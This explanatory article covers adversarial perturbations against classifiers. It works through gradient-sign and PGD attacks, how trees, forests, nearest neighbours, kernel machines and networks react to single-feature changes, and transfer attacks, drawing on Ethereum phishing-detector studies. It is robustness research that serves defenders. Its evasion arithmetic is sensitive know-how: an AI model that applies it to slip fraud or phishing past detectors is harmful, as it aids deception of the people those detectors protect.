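# How adversarial attacks affect learning algorithms differently, and how defenders use the difference

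## Classifiers, attacks and ways of comparing the damage

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, and the change is called a perturbation. The same perturbation can harm some classifiers much more than others. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations*, Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on the same data to detect phishing among transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, then increased the recorded value of every transaction by 1%. The accuracy of a random forest fell from 0.99 to 0.69, while that of a nearest-neighbour classifier stayed at 0.96.

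Spam filters were an early target. The first learned filters identified words typical of spam, and spammers responded by padding their mail with innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game in which an adversary incurs a penalty for each feature it changes. The adversary looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that will get a message through, and gives up if that penalty exceeds the value of delivery. This adversary knew the filter completely, an assumption that Lowd and Meek dropped in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network output a chosen wrong label. On some image collections the changes were too small to see, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with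 different settings or separate training data. Because of this transfer between models, an attacker might not need access to the target network. How often transfer happens depends on the task. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found that minimal perturbations transferred less on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than earlier work had found on handwritten digits.

### What the classifiers compute

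Every classifier below takes as input a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features. The features of an image are its pixel brightnesses, and those of a transaction record include the amount and the time.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by which side of a threshold the sum, written w·x + b, falls on. Logistic regression converts the sum into a probability, and softmax regression keeps one such sum for each class. A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses the weights that leave the widest margin between the classes. Naive Bayes, the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues studied, also adds up a separate term for each feature, the logarithm of how many times more likely that feature value is in spam than in ordinary mail.

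A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features ("is the value above 0.4?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. These tests divide the input space into boxes. The output is constant inside a box and can change abruptly at its edge. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random resample of the data, and chooses each test from a random subset of the features. It outputs the label that most trees give.

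The k-nearest-neighbours method stores the training examples rather than fitting a model to them in advance. To classify a new input, it finds the k closest examples and returns their most common label. Distance depends on the units of each feature, so a feature with values in the millions will outweigh one that ranges from 0 to 1 unless the features are rescaled.

Kernel machines also compare a new input with stored examples, but they learn how much weight each example deserves. Their output is

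f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is the label of training example xᵢ (+1 or −1), αᵢ its learned weight, and K a measure of similarity. A common choice, the radial basis function or RBF kernel, is K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which fades towards zero as x moves away from xᵢ. Far from all the training data, only the constant b remains.

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class.

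Much depends, for an attacker, on whether a small change to the input changes the model's output. In linear models, neural networks and kernel machines with a smooth kernel, a small change shifts the scores slightly, so the attacker can use calculus to find the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. In trees, forests and nearest neighbours, the output doesn't change until the input crosses a boundary, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

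### Perturbations and budgets

Write the perturbation as δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. Without a limit on δ the exercise is trivial, since anyone can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7. An experiment therefore sets a budget, a limit on how large the perturbation may be or on which features it may touch. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list the usual measures of size:

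- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0 is the number of features that change at all.

L∞ and L2 can give very different results. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a perturbation of size 0.25 by L∞ and 7 by L2. Switching one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 by both. The single-pixel change is therefore four times as large as the other by L∞ but one-seventh as large by L2, so whether a single-feature perturbation counts as mild or severe depends on the measure.

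Neither measure suits a table of transactions very well, because timestamps and amounts have no common unit and a fraudster may control one but not the other. Lowd and Meek handle this with a linear cost, Σ aᵢ|xᵢ′ − xᵢ|, where xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the original and altered values of feature i, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. An infinite aᵢ means that the attacker cannot change that feature.

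### The gradient-sign attack and its iterated form

Most direct attacks on neural networks start from the loss J(θ, x, y), which grows as a model with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct label y for input x. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states the white-box problem as finding the perturbation δ within the budget that makes this loss as large as possible. Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen a wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that produced it.

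*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found a shortcut by starting with a linear model. A perturbation δ shifts the model's weighted sum by w·δ. If no feature may move by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every feature by exactly ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n features and weights of average magnitude m, the sum moves by εmn. For 784 features, an average magnitude of 0.05 and a limit of 0.1, changes that each move the sum by only 0.005 on average together move it by about 3.9.

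For a neural network the same reasoning applies to the loss after approximating it by a straight line around x. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, +1 or −1. In practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for pixels, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. With an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs.

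A single step relies on the straight-line approximation holding all the way to the edge of the budget. The iterated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Under an L∞ budget, the projection Π clips any feature that is more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range. The starting point x⁽⁰⁾ is either the original input or a random point within the budget.

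For logistic regression the approximation is exact, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits with the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier reached 99.9% error and a maxout network, a type of neural network, reached 89.4%. The ten-point gap does not establish that the maxout network is more robust, because FGSM is only approximate for the network and a better attack might have caused more errors.

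### Four designs of experiment

Studies that report how an attack "affects" different classifiers may have done quite different things.

A fixed-rule change, such as adding 1% to each transaction value, applies one rule to every input without consulting any model. All the classifiers receive the same inputs, so their results can be compared directly and indicate how heavily each one relies on the changed feature. The results give little guidance about an attacker who can choose the change, because a classifier that withstands a 1% increase may fail after a 30% increase or a decrease.

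In a direct attack, the attacker optimises the perturbation against the classifier under test, either using its internals (a white-box attack) or sending it queries and observing the answers (a form of black-box attack). A successful attack proves that the classifier gets some input within the budget wrong, but a failed attack does not prove that no such input exists. For example, FGSM computed from a decision tree's own gradient would nearly always return a perturbation of zero, so the tree would look perfectly robust. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a classifier appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker, although adversarial examples exist. Comparing families of classifiers is also difficult, because an attack suited to trees and an attack suited to networks are different algorithms and may differ in strength.

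A transfer attack uses one model, the surrogate, to build the perturbation and then tries it on another, the target. FGSM results for a tree, a forest or nearest neighbours require a gradient that is approximated or borrowed from another model, so they are often transfer results. The outcome depends on both models. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Adversarial examples built on the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, while examples built on the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary one a rate of 40.9%. A low rate may mean that the target is robust or that the surrogate was a poor guide to it. How well an attack transfers depends partly on gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models'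 loss gradients at the same input.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence in place and designs the attack around it. The attack may be direct or work by transfer. A claim that a defence holds against an informed attacker needs evidence from adaptive attacks, as defensive distillation shows. This defence trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs. Existing attacks failed to find adversarial examples against it, but Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), worked out why, built new attacks, and concluded that the defence had only limited value.

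The word "targeted" is also confusing because its meaning varies between papers. Serban and colleagues, like most of the literature, use it for attacks that try to produce one particular wrong label. Alghuried and colleagues use it for attacks on transactions of one particular class. They call random changes to features "untargeted attacks", though some of these are fixed-rule changes as defined above.

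### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it. Dividing the drop by the accuracy before the attack gives the relative drop. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack and budget, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated. The attack success rate is usually the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. It equals the relative drop unless the attack also turns some errors into correct answers, which a fixed-rule change can do by accident. For transfer, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) reports the share of adversarial examples built to fool one model that another model also misclassifies.

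Ranking classifiers by how much accuracy they lose under attack can give the opposite order from ranking them by the accuracy they have left. When Alghuried and colleagues replaced the sender's address in every transaction, the accuracy of their random forest fell from 0.99 to 0.87 and that of nearest neighbours from 0.94 to 0.85. The forest lost more in both absolute terms (0.12 against 0.09) and relative terms, but it was still the more accurate of the two, so someone choosing a classifier to run under that attack would pick it.

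Researchers can also compare classifiers by finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input and averaging over inputs. This measure needs no budget fixed in advance, but it can rank classifiers differently from robust accuracy. Suppose two classifiers are perfect on clean data. Classifier A first fails at a perturbation of 0.05 on half the inputs and at 0.5 on the other half, while classifier B first fails at 0.2 on every input. A has the higher average, 0.275 to 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, B has the higher robust accuracy, 100% to 50%, but at a budget of 0.3, A does, 50% to zero. In practice, the search for the smallest perturbation is approximate, so its result is an upper limit on the true minimum.

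Accuracy can also mislead when one class dominates the data, because a classifier that gives every input the same label still scores that label's share. In the first Ethereum dataset, 15,989 of 23,472 transactions (68%) are benign. After the change to the transaction value, the random forest labelled 23,353 of them benign, so its accuracy of 0.69 was barely above what it would have scored by labelling them all benign. An earlier version of the study, *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024), includes a second dataset on which the random forest, a decision tree and nearest neighbours all scored 80.22% after a change to the addresses. This is exactly the benign share of the test set (11,431 of 14,249), and none of the three detected any phishing or scam transactions.

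The majority share is a floor on accuracy only in this sort of collapse. An attack that pushes majority-class inputs across the boundary can reduce accuracy well below it, as when FGSM perturbations took the tree on the second dataset from 99.64% to 9.54%. The floor also depends on the dataset. It is 10% for ten equally common digits, so a drop of 0.3 may be a moderate loss on one dataset and a total collapse on another. Recall, the share of a given class that the classifier detects, shows the difference. The forest with 0.69 accuracy labelled only 119 transactions as phishing, so it can have caught at most 119 of 7,483 phishing cases, less than 2%.

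## How each kind of classifier responds when one feature changes

The simplest perturbation adds an amount d to one feature, xⱼ, and leaves the rest alone. Its effect follows from the classifier's formula, so a small invented example is enough to show why the same change can ruin one model and spare another. Take a transaction with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5 whose correct label is phishing, and four classifiers that all label it correctly:

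- The linear rule outputs phishing if 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2 is negative.
- The tree outputs phishing if x₁ is at most 0.25.
- The forest has five trees. Four of them test only x₁, and output phishing up to thresholds of 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The fifth tests only x₂ and outputs phishing at x₂ = 0.5.
- The nearest-neighbour rule, with k = 1, stores a phishing example at (0.2, 0.6) and a benign one at (0.9, 0.8).

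The attacker wants a benign label and starts by raising x₁. We compare classifiers by their flipping shift, the smallest increase d in x₁ that changes the label.

### Linear models

Adding d to feature j changes a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, by wⱼd. The change is the same for every input, and doubling d doubles it. If the score starts at s, it reaches zero, where the label flips, at d = −s/wⱼ. For an input with a score of 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.9 and a weight of 2 on x₁, this means raising x₁ by 0.45. Lowering x₁ makes the score more negative, so the label stays the same.

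In a linear classifier, a large enough shift in one feature, in the right direction, will change the classification of any input unless that feature's weight is zero. The attacker is limited by the budget or by the range of values the feature can take. In naive Bayes, changing one feature also changes only that feature's term in the score, but the term may not be linear in the feature's value, so doubling the shift may not double the effect.

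### Trees and forests

A tree's output stays the same until the feature crosses a threshold on the path that the input follows. In the example, the label stays the same up to d = 0.05 and flips just above that, when x₁ passes 0.25. If the path doesn't test feature j, changing that feature has no effect, even if other branches test it.

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box in the input space, so the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the tree's prediction is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives an algorithm that computes this distance exactly, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

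The forest starts with a 5–0 vote for phishing. The vote becomes 4–1 when x₁ passes 0.25 and 3–2 when it passes 0.40. The label flips only when x₁ passes 0.60, which takes a shift of just over 0.40. This is eight times the shift that flips the single tree, even though one of the forest's trees has the same threshold as that tree. The forest withstands more because its thresholds are spread out. If the four trees had cut x₁ at 0.25, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28, the forest would have flipped at a shift of just over 0.07. Trees trained on resamples of the same data tend to have similar thresholds when the data have an obvious place to cut, and voting then adds little protection.

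Boosted trees are trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. The model sums their numerical leaf values instead of counting votes. If changing a feature moves the input to a different leaf in one tree, the sum changes by the difference between the two leaf values, so one tree with large values can outweigh several others.

Finding the smallest perturbation that evades a tree ensemble is NP-complete when the attacker may change every feature, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. The search is easy when only one feature may change. If the ensemble has K thresholds on that feature, they divide its range into K + 1 intervals, and the output is constant within each, so an attacker can try one value from every interval. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives a more efficient method, which goes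 through each tree once and records every leaf that the input could reach if a single feature changed. It then uses these records to find the single-feature change that is most damaging to the ensemble as a whole.

The label may also flip back as the feature keeps rising. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as three nearby inputs that differ only in one feature, where the middle one gets a different label from the two on either side. The team trained boosted trees to estimate whether a breast mass was malignant. The estimated likelihood dropped sharply and then rose again over a tiny range of one feature, the average number of concave points in the cell outlines. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. The team found glitches in almost every published tree ensemble it examined, so if adding d = 0.1 to a feature leaves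 the label unchanged, adding d = 0.03 might still flip it.

Not every flip near a threshold is a mistake, however. Chandra and colleagues examined small changes to 2,200 test inputs for another published ensemble and found 258 cases in which the label changed. In 35 of them, training examples within the same small distance of the input had different labels, so the classifier may have been following a real boundary. In 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, and the rest had too few nearby examples to judge.

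### Nearest neighbours

Raising one feature by a large amount moves the input away from most of the stored examples, and it is tempting to conclude that nearest neighbours must be very sensitive to it. But the label depends on which example is closest, and much of the movement cancels out. Let a be a stored phishing example and b a stored benign one. Before the change, the gap between the squared distances is

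g = ‖x − a‖² − ‖x − b‖²

and x is closer to a when g is negative. Adding d to feature j adds 2d(xⱼ − aⱼ) + d² to the squared distance from a, and 2d(xⱼ − bⱼ) + d² to that from b. The d² terms and the xⱼ terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving a change in the gap of

2d(bⱼ − aⱼ).

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the effect of shifting feature j depends on how much the two competing neighbours differ in that feature. If they have the same value, no shift in feature j, however large, changes which of them is closer.

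In the example, the squared distances are 0.01 to the phishing point and 0.58 to the benign one, so the gap g is −0.57. The two points differ by 0.7 in x₁, so g rises by 1.4d and reaches zero at d = 0.57/1.4, or about 0.41.

With many stored examples, b must come closer than every phishing example. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, write this as one inequality for each phishing example xᵢ. For an input z, a perturbation δ and a benign example xⱼ, they require

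δ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + (‖z − xᵢ‖² − ‖z − xⱼ‖²)/2 ≥ 0.

If δ changes a single feature by d, each inequality becomes an upper or lower limit on d, unless the two examples being compared have the same value of that feature, in which case d has no effect on the inequality. Together, the limits give the range of shifts, if any, that make that benign example the nearest. The smallest such shift across all benign examples is the exact answer. Wang and colleagues show that for k = 1 the exact minimum can be found in polynomial time even when all features can change at once, unlike for tree ensembles. For larger k, a majority of the k nearest examples must be benign, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

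If d keeps growing, the terms 2d(bⱼ − aⱼ) eventually outweigh all the other terms. The nearest neighbour is then whichever stored example has the highest value of feature j, and the input takes that example's label.

### Kernel machines and neural networks

For models with smooth scores, the usual tool is the local gradient. A small d changes the score f by approximately d · ∂f/∂xⱼ, which is the linear formula with a slope that varies from input to input. For an RBF kernel machine the slope is

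∂f/∂xⱼ = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ) K(xᵢ, x)

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in training example i. An example contributes to the slope if it differs from the input in feature j and is also close enough for K to be appreciable.

The slope at one point can be a poor guide to the flipping shift. Suppose a kernel machine uses the same two stored points as the nearest-neighbour rule, with equal weights and b = 0. Its score, K(benign, x) − K(phishing, x), changes sign exactly where the two distances are equal, so the true flipping shift is again 0.41 for any γ. With γ = 1, the score is −0.43 and its slope in x₁ is 0.78, which predicts a flipping shift of 0.55. With γ = 10, the kernel fades faster and the benign example adds almost nothing to the score at the starting point. The slope falls to 0.04, and the predicted shift rises to about 21. The boundary has not moved, but an attacker who relied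 on the gradient would conclude that x₁ was almost useless, which is a small example of gradient masking. When b is not zero, its sign determines the label at very large shifts, where the kernel terms have faded away.

For a network whose hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, the score along one feature is a chain of straight segments. It bends wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Consider the network

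2·max(0, x₁) − 3·max(0, x₂) − 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + 0.2

with a negative score again meaning phishing. At the example input its score and slope are the same as those of the linear rule, −0.9 and 2. But the last hidden unit switches on at x₁ = 0.5, when the score has reached −0.3, and the slope becomes −2. No increase in x₁ ever flips the label. If the coefficient were +4 in place of −4, the slope would steepen to 6 and the label would flip at d = 0.35, earlier than for the linear rule.

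Such a network has no jumps, unlike a tree ensemble, which limits how abruptly it can oscillate. Chandra and colleagues measure the sharpness of a glitch by dividing the smaller of its two changes in output by the distance between the outer inputs. They prove that if a model's output never changes faster than L per unit of input, the sharpness is at most L/2. This limit is weak when L is large, and the score can still cross the boundary by changing steadily.

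### The effect of scaling

The tree is by far the weakest of the four classifiers on x₁, and the other three flip at shifts between 0.40 and 0.45. This order depends on the feature and its units. Suppose the defender divides x₁ by ten before computing distances. The two stored points now differ by 0.07 in that feature, the squared distance to the benign point falls to 0.0949, and the gap starts at −0.0849. The flipping shift is now 0.61 in the new units, or about 6.1 in the original ones, fifteen times what it was. If x₁ cannot exceed 1, the attacker can no longer flip the label by changing x₁ alone.

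The defender has gained less than this suggests, as the flipping shifts for the other feature show:

| Classifier | Flipping shift in x₁ | Flipping shift in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | +0.45 | −0.30 |
| Tree | just above +0.05 | none |
| Forest | just above +0.40 | none |
| Nearest neighbour | +0.41 | +1.43 |
| Nearest neighbour, x₁ divided by ten | +6.1 | +0.21 |

Scaling down x₁ makes x₂ account for most of the distance, so the shift in x₂ needed to flip the label falls from 1.43 to 0.21. The tree was the most fragile classifier when x₁ changed, but changing x₂ has no effect on it because it never tests x₂. The forest can lose only one vote when x₂ changes.

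Multiplying x₁ by ten has a much smaller effect. The shift needed to flip the prediction falls from 0.41 to 0.35. A larger multiplier can't lower it further, because a shift of 0.35 brings x₁ to the midpoint between the two stored points.

Changing a feature's units hardly affects a tree. A tree retrained on x₁/10 would put its threshold at 0.025 instead of 0.25, and the shift needed to flip its prediction would still be 0.05 in the original units. A linear model could compensate by raising the weight from 2 to 20, but most training methods penalise large weights, so the retrained model will usually rely on the feature somewhat less.

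Practitioners often standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A shift of d then becomes d divided by that standard deviation, which can be very large for a feature that hardly varies in the training data. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a shift of 0.1 moves the standardised feature by 10. Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, explain why a linear model may give such features a weight. On ordinary data, a nearly constant feature adds a nearly constant amount to the score, which the offset b absorbs, so the weight does no visible harm until an attacker moves the feature.

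Some models learn the scaling from the data. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) test one such model, the recursive feature machine, in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. It uses a matrix M in the kernel to stretch some directions of the input space and shrink others. Training repeatedly updates M from the model's gradients, so the directions in which the output changes most count for more in the next round. The recursive feature machines kept nearly all the robustness of the ordinary kernel machine, although further rounds of updates could reduce it.

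### Redundant features and regularisation

Suppose the data contain two identical copies of x₁. A linear learner that penalises the sum of squared weights will split the weight of 2 into 1 and 1, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². An attacker who can change only one copy then needs a shift of 0.90 instead of 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the required shift rises from 0.41 to 0.76. The forest may become immune to a change in one copy. If the trees with thresholds 0.25 and 0.60 test one copy and the trees with thresholds 0.40 and 0.70 test the other, changing one copy flips at most two of the five votes.

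This protection disappears if both copies change together. The linear rule goes back to 0.45 and the forest to 0.40, while the nearest-neighbour rule ends up slightly worse than before, at 0.38, because the duplicated feature now counts twice in the distance. The second Ethereum dataset has a real pair of related features, the timestamp of each transaction and the number of the block that contains it. A sender who delays a transaction changes both. Artificially changing the timestamp alone reduced the accuracy of Alghuried and colleagues' random forest as much as changing both, so the second record of time did not help it.

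Regularisation, the penalty that training places on complex models, affects how a linear model divides weight among overlapping features. An L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of absolute weights, is the same for weights of 1 and 1 as for weights of 2 and 0, and it tends to produce models that use few features. Kantchelian and colleagues found that a linear digit classifier with an L1 penalty was significantly easier to fool than one with a squared penalty, and attributed this to the large weights it placed on a few pixels. Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already warned in *Nightmare at Test Time* against giving too much weight to any single feature, partly because a sensor may fail.

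Spreading the weight across features protects against large changes to a few features but can leave a classifier more vulnerable to small changes in many. If the attacker can make a total change of r, divided among the features in any way, the score moves by at most r·max|wᵢ|, and the best attack puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. If every feature can instead move by up to ε, the score moves by at most ε·Σ|wᵢ|, the same limit as in the gradient-sign attack. For example, suppose one classifier has weights of (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has weights of (2, 0, 0, 0). A change of 0.5 to one feature moves the first score by 0.5 and the second by up to 1. A change of 0.5 to all four moves the first by up to 2 and the second still by only 1. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), an SVM with a penalty on its largest weight best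 withstood attacks on few features, while a standard SVM was safer against attacks spread over many.

The same study measures the evenness of the weights by Σ|wᵢ| / (n·max|wᵢ|), where n is the number of features. The value is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 1/n when one feature has all the weight. For the linear rule in the example it is 5/6. Evenness is an incomplete measure of security because it ignores how far an attacker can move each feature. A weight of 2 is harmless on a feature that can move by 0.01 but serious on one that can move by 100. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) compared evenness with the measured difficulty of evasion in 200 linear classifiers and concluded that evenness may be unsuitable because it doesn't account for how the data are distributed. The paper's method simulates attacks while choosing which words a spam filter should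 use. The resulting filters forced attackers to change more words, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered mail.

In tree ensembles, an L1 penalty acts on the leaves and discourages extra splits, so it may have the opposite effect from the one it has on linear models. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into the regions between thresholds and count those from which changing one chosen feature can move the output by more than a set amount. They trained boosted ensembles of 20 to 40 trees on Adult, a standard dataset of personal and employment records, using four penalty strengths, and examined 13 features one at a time. Stronger penalties generally left fewer sensitive regions and hardly affected predictive performance. However, the count weights all regions equally, including those that contain no real records.

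### Encodings and piled-up values

Classifiers take numbers as input, so the defender must convert each blockchain address, which is a string of characters, into numbers. The conversion method determines what "changing one feature" means.

One method gives each address an arbitrary whole number, so replacing address 12 with address 48,000 changes the feature by 47,988. The size of this change is meaningless, but a linear model still multiplies it by a weight. A tree may happen to place both addresses on the same side of a threshold, and a nearest-neighbour rule treats addresses 12 and 13 as nearly identical.

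One-hot encoding gives every address its own column, which contains 1 for transactions with that address and 0 for all others. A new address now changes two columns. The linear score moves by the difference between their weights, and a tree responds only if its path tests for the old address or the new one. The squared distance between any two different addresses is 2. If the phishing neighbour shares the old address and the benign neighbour shares the new one, the gap g moves by 4, which would outweigh the −0.57 in the example. If neither neighbour has either address, the gap doesn't move. A budget of one changed column would forbid every valid change of address. Kantchelian and colleagues allow for this by constraining their search so that exactly one column in the group is 1.

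An address that never appeared in the training data has no number or column of its own, so the encoder may, for example, set every column to zero. The addresses that defeated all three classifiers on the second Ethereum dataset were random and new in this way. The fact that such different classifiers failed in the same way suggests a shared cause, perhaps the encoding or a heavy dependence on addresses in the data.

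The loss of accuracy across a dataset depends on how many inputs have a flipping shift smaller than d. If the flipping shifts are spread out, accuracy declines gradually as d grows, but if many inputs have the same value, a tree can start to misclassify them all at once. Suppose most of the phishing transactions in a dataset have a value of exactly 0 and every benign one has a value of at least 0.001. A tree will probably put its threshold between them, at 0.0005. Adding 0.01 to every value moves all the zeros above the threshold. The same addition changes the score of a linear model with a weight of 2 by only 0.02. It changes the nearest-neighbour gap by 0.02(bⱼ − aⱼ), which is at most 0.02 if the feature runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying every value by 1.01 would leave the zeros unchanged, so the tree would still label them correctly.

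This may explain a puzzle in the Ethereum results. Alghuried and colleagues call the 1% change to transaction values that badly degraded the forest but not nearest neighbours "uniform". It also degraded the tree, but a "proportional" change of 1% had almost no effect on any of the three. Many zero-value transactions in one class would produce this pattern if the uniform change added a fixed amount to every value, because a 1% increase leaves a zero unchanged. This explanation is a conjecture, and a cluster of very small values would have much the same effect.

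### Can a family be robust as such?

The classifier's family determines the shape of the response. A linear model's score changes in proportion to d, a tree's output changes in steps, and a nearest-neighbour rule's response depends on the competing neighbours. The size of d that changes the label depends on the weights, thresholds or stored examples that training produced, and on how the defender preprocessed the feature. Calling a classifier vulnerable therefore requires specifying the feature, its preprocessing and the attacker's budget. In the table above, the tree is the most fragile classifier on one feature and immune on the other, and dividing x₁ by ten makes the nearest-neighbour rule weak on x₂ instead of x₁.

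Claims that a whole family of classifiers is robust usually hold some of these conditions fixed, which is easy to overlook. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 is as robust as any classifier can be when the attacker must keep each perturbed training example within its own cell, the set of points closer to the original example than to any other training example. By definition, the classifier gives every point in that cell the right label, so an attacker can change the label only by moving the example outside the cell.

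Training a model to resist one kind of perturbation can make it more vulnerable to others. Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels to the training data of a boosted ensemble. Of all the models they tested, the new ensemble best withstood attacks that changed few pixels. But by the other three measures of perturbation size, including L2 and L∞, smaller perturbations were enough to fool it than to fool the original ensemble.

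The choice of features can reverse how kinds of classifier rank in resisting attack. Izmailov and colleagues attacked a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network trained to tell 3s from 8s, changing many pixels at a time. The linear model was the easiest to fool when the classifiers used all 784 pixels. With only the 17 most informative pixels, all three made fewer errors under attack, and the linear model held up better than the others as the attacks grew stronger.

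Yadav and colleagues ask whether model families form a hierarchy of robustness, possibly a different one for each dataset. They find kernel machines more robust than ordinarily trained networks, but they stress the need for proper tuning and cite earlier work that found SVMs with a Gaussian kernel fragile. The arithmetic for one feature rules out a single hierarchy that holds for every feature and budget. Only measurements can show whether one family usually does better on the features that attackers can change in practice.

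## When an attack made on one model works on another

Whether a transfer attack works depends on how much the surrogate and target models have in common near the attacked input. Theories of transfer differ mainly on what the models share.

### The first-order analysis

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) starts from the target's loss on the altered input. A small perturbation δ to an input x raises that loss by about δ·gₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of the target's loss at x. The gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same point is gₛ. The approximation holds for larger perturbations if the target is linear or curves only gently.

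The attacker doesn't know gₜ and therefore chooses the δ that makes δ·gₛ as large as possible. Under an L2 budget of ε, this is a step of length ε in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, δ = ε gₛ/‖gₛ‖. Putting this δ into the target's loss gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (gₛ·gₜ)/‖gₛ‖ ≤ ε‖gₜ‖.

The right-hand side is the effect of a direct attack, which uses gₜ itself. A transfer attack can equal it but not exceed it, as long as the straight-line approximation holds. From this analysis Demontis and colleagues derive three quantities:

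- The target gradient size, S = ‖gₜ‖, limits the damage that any attack can do, whatever the surrogate.
- The gradient alignment, R = (gₛ·gₜ)/(‖gₛ‖‖gₜ‖), is the share of the direct attack's effect that the transfer attack achieves.
- The variance of the surrogate's loss, V, is how much the loss at a given point changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a new sample of the same kind of data.

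Under an L2 budget, the rise in loss is ε × R × S. The variance V is not in this formula, but it matters because most attacks take many steps to try to reach a peak of the surrogate's loss. If V is high, that peak may result only from the surrogate's particular training set, and the target, which has its own training data, may have no peak there.

Demontis and colleagues warn that S and V are comparable only between models that come from the same learning algorithm. A linear SVM can have larger gradients than a neural network without being more vulnerable. For example, multiplying a linear classifier's weights and offset by ten changes neither the labels it assigns nor the shifts needed to flip them, but it makes the gradient of a loss proportional to the score ten times as large. Alignment doesn't have this problem, because multiplying either gradient by a positive number leaves the cosine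 between them unchanged.

### An example with two gradients

Suppose that the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the surrogate's is (1, 3). The target is more sensitive to the first feature and the surrogate to the second. Both gradients have length √10, and their inner product is 3 + 3 = 6, so the alignment is 6/10 = 0.6. The share of the direct attack's effect that survives transfer depends on the budget:

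| Budget | Perturbation chosen on the surrogate | Rise in the target's loss | Rise under direct attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length of ε | (0.32ε, 0.95ε) | 1.90ε | 3.16ε | 60% |
| One feature, by up to ε | (0, ε) | ε | 3ε | 33% |
| Every feature, by up to ε | (ε, ε) | 4ε | 4ε | 100% |

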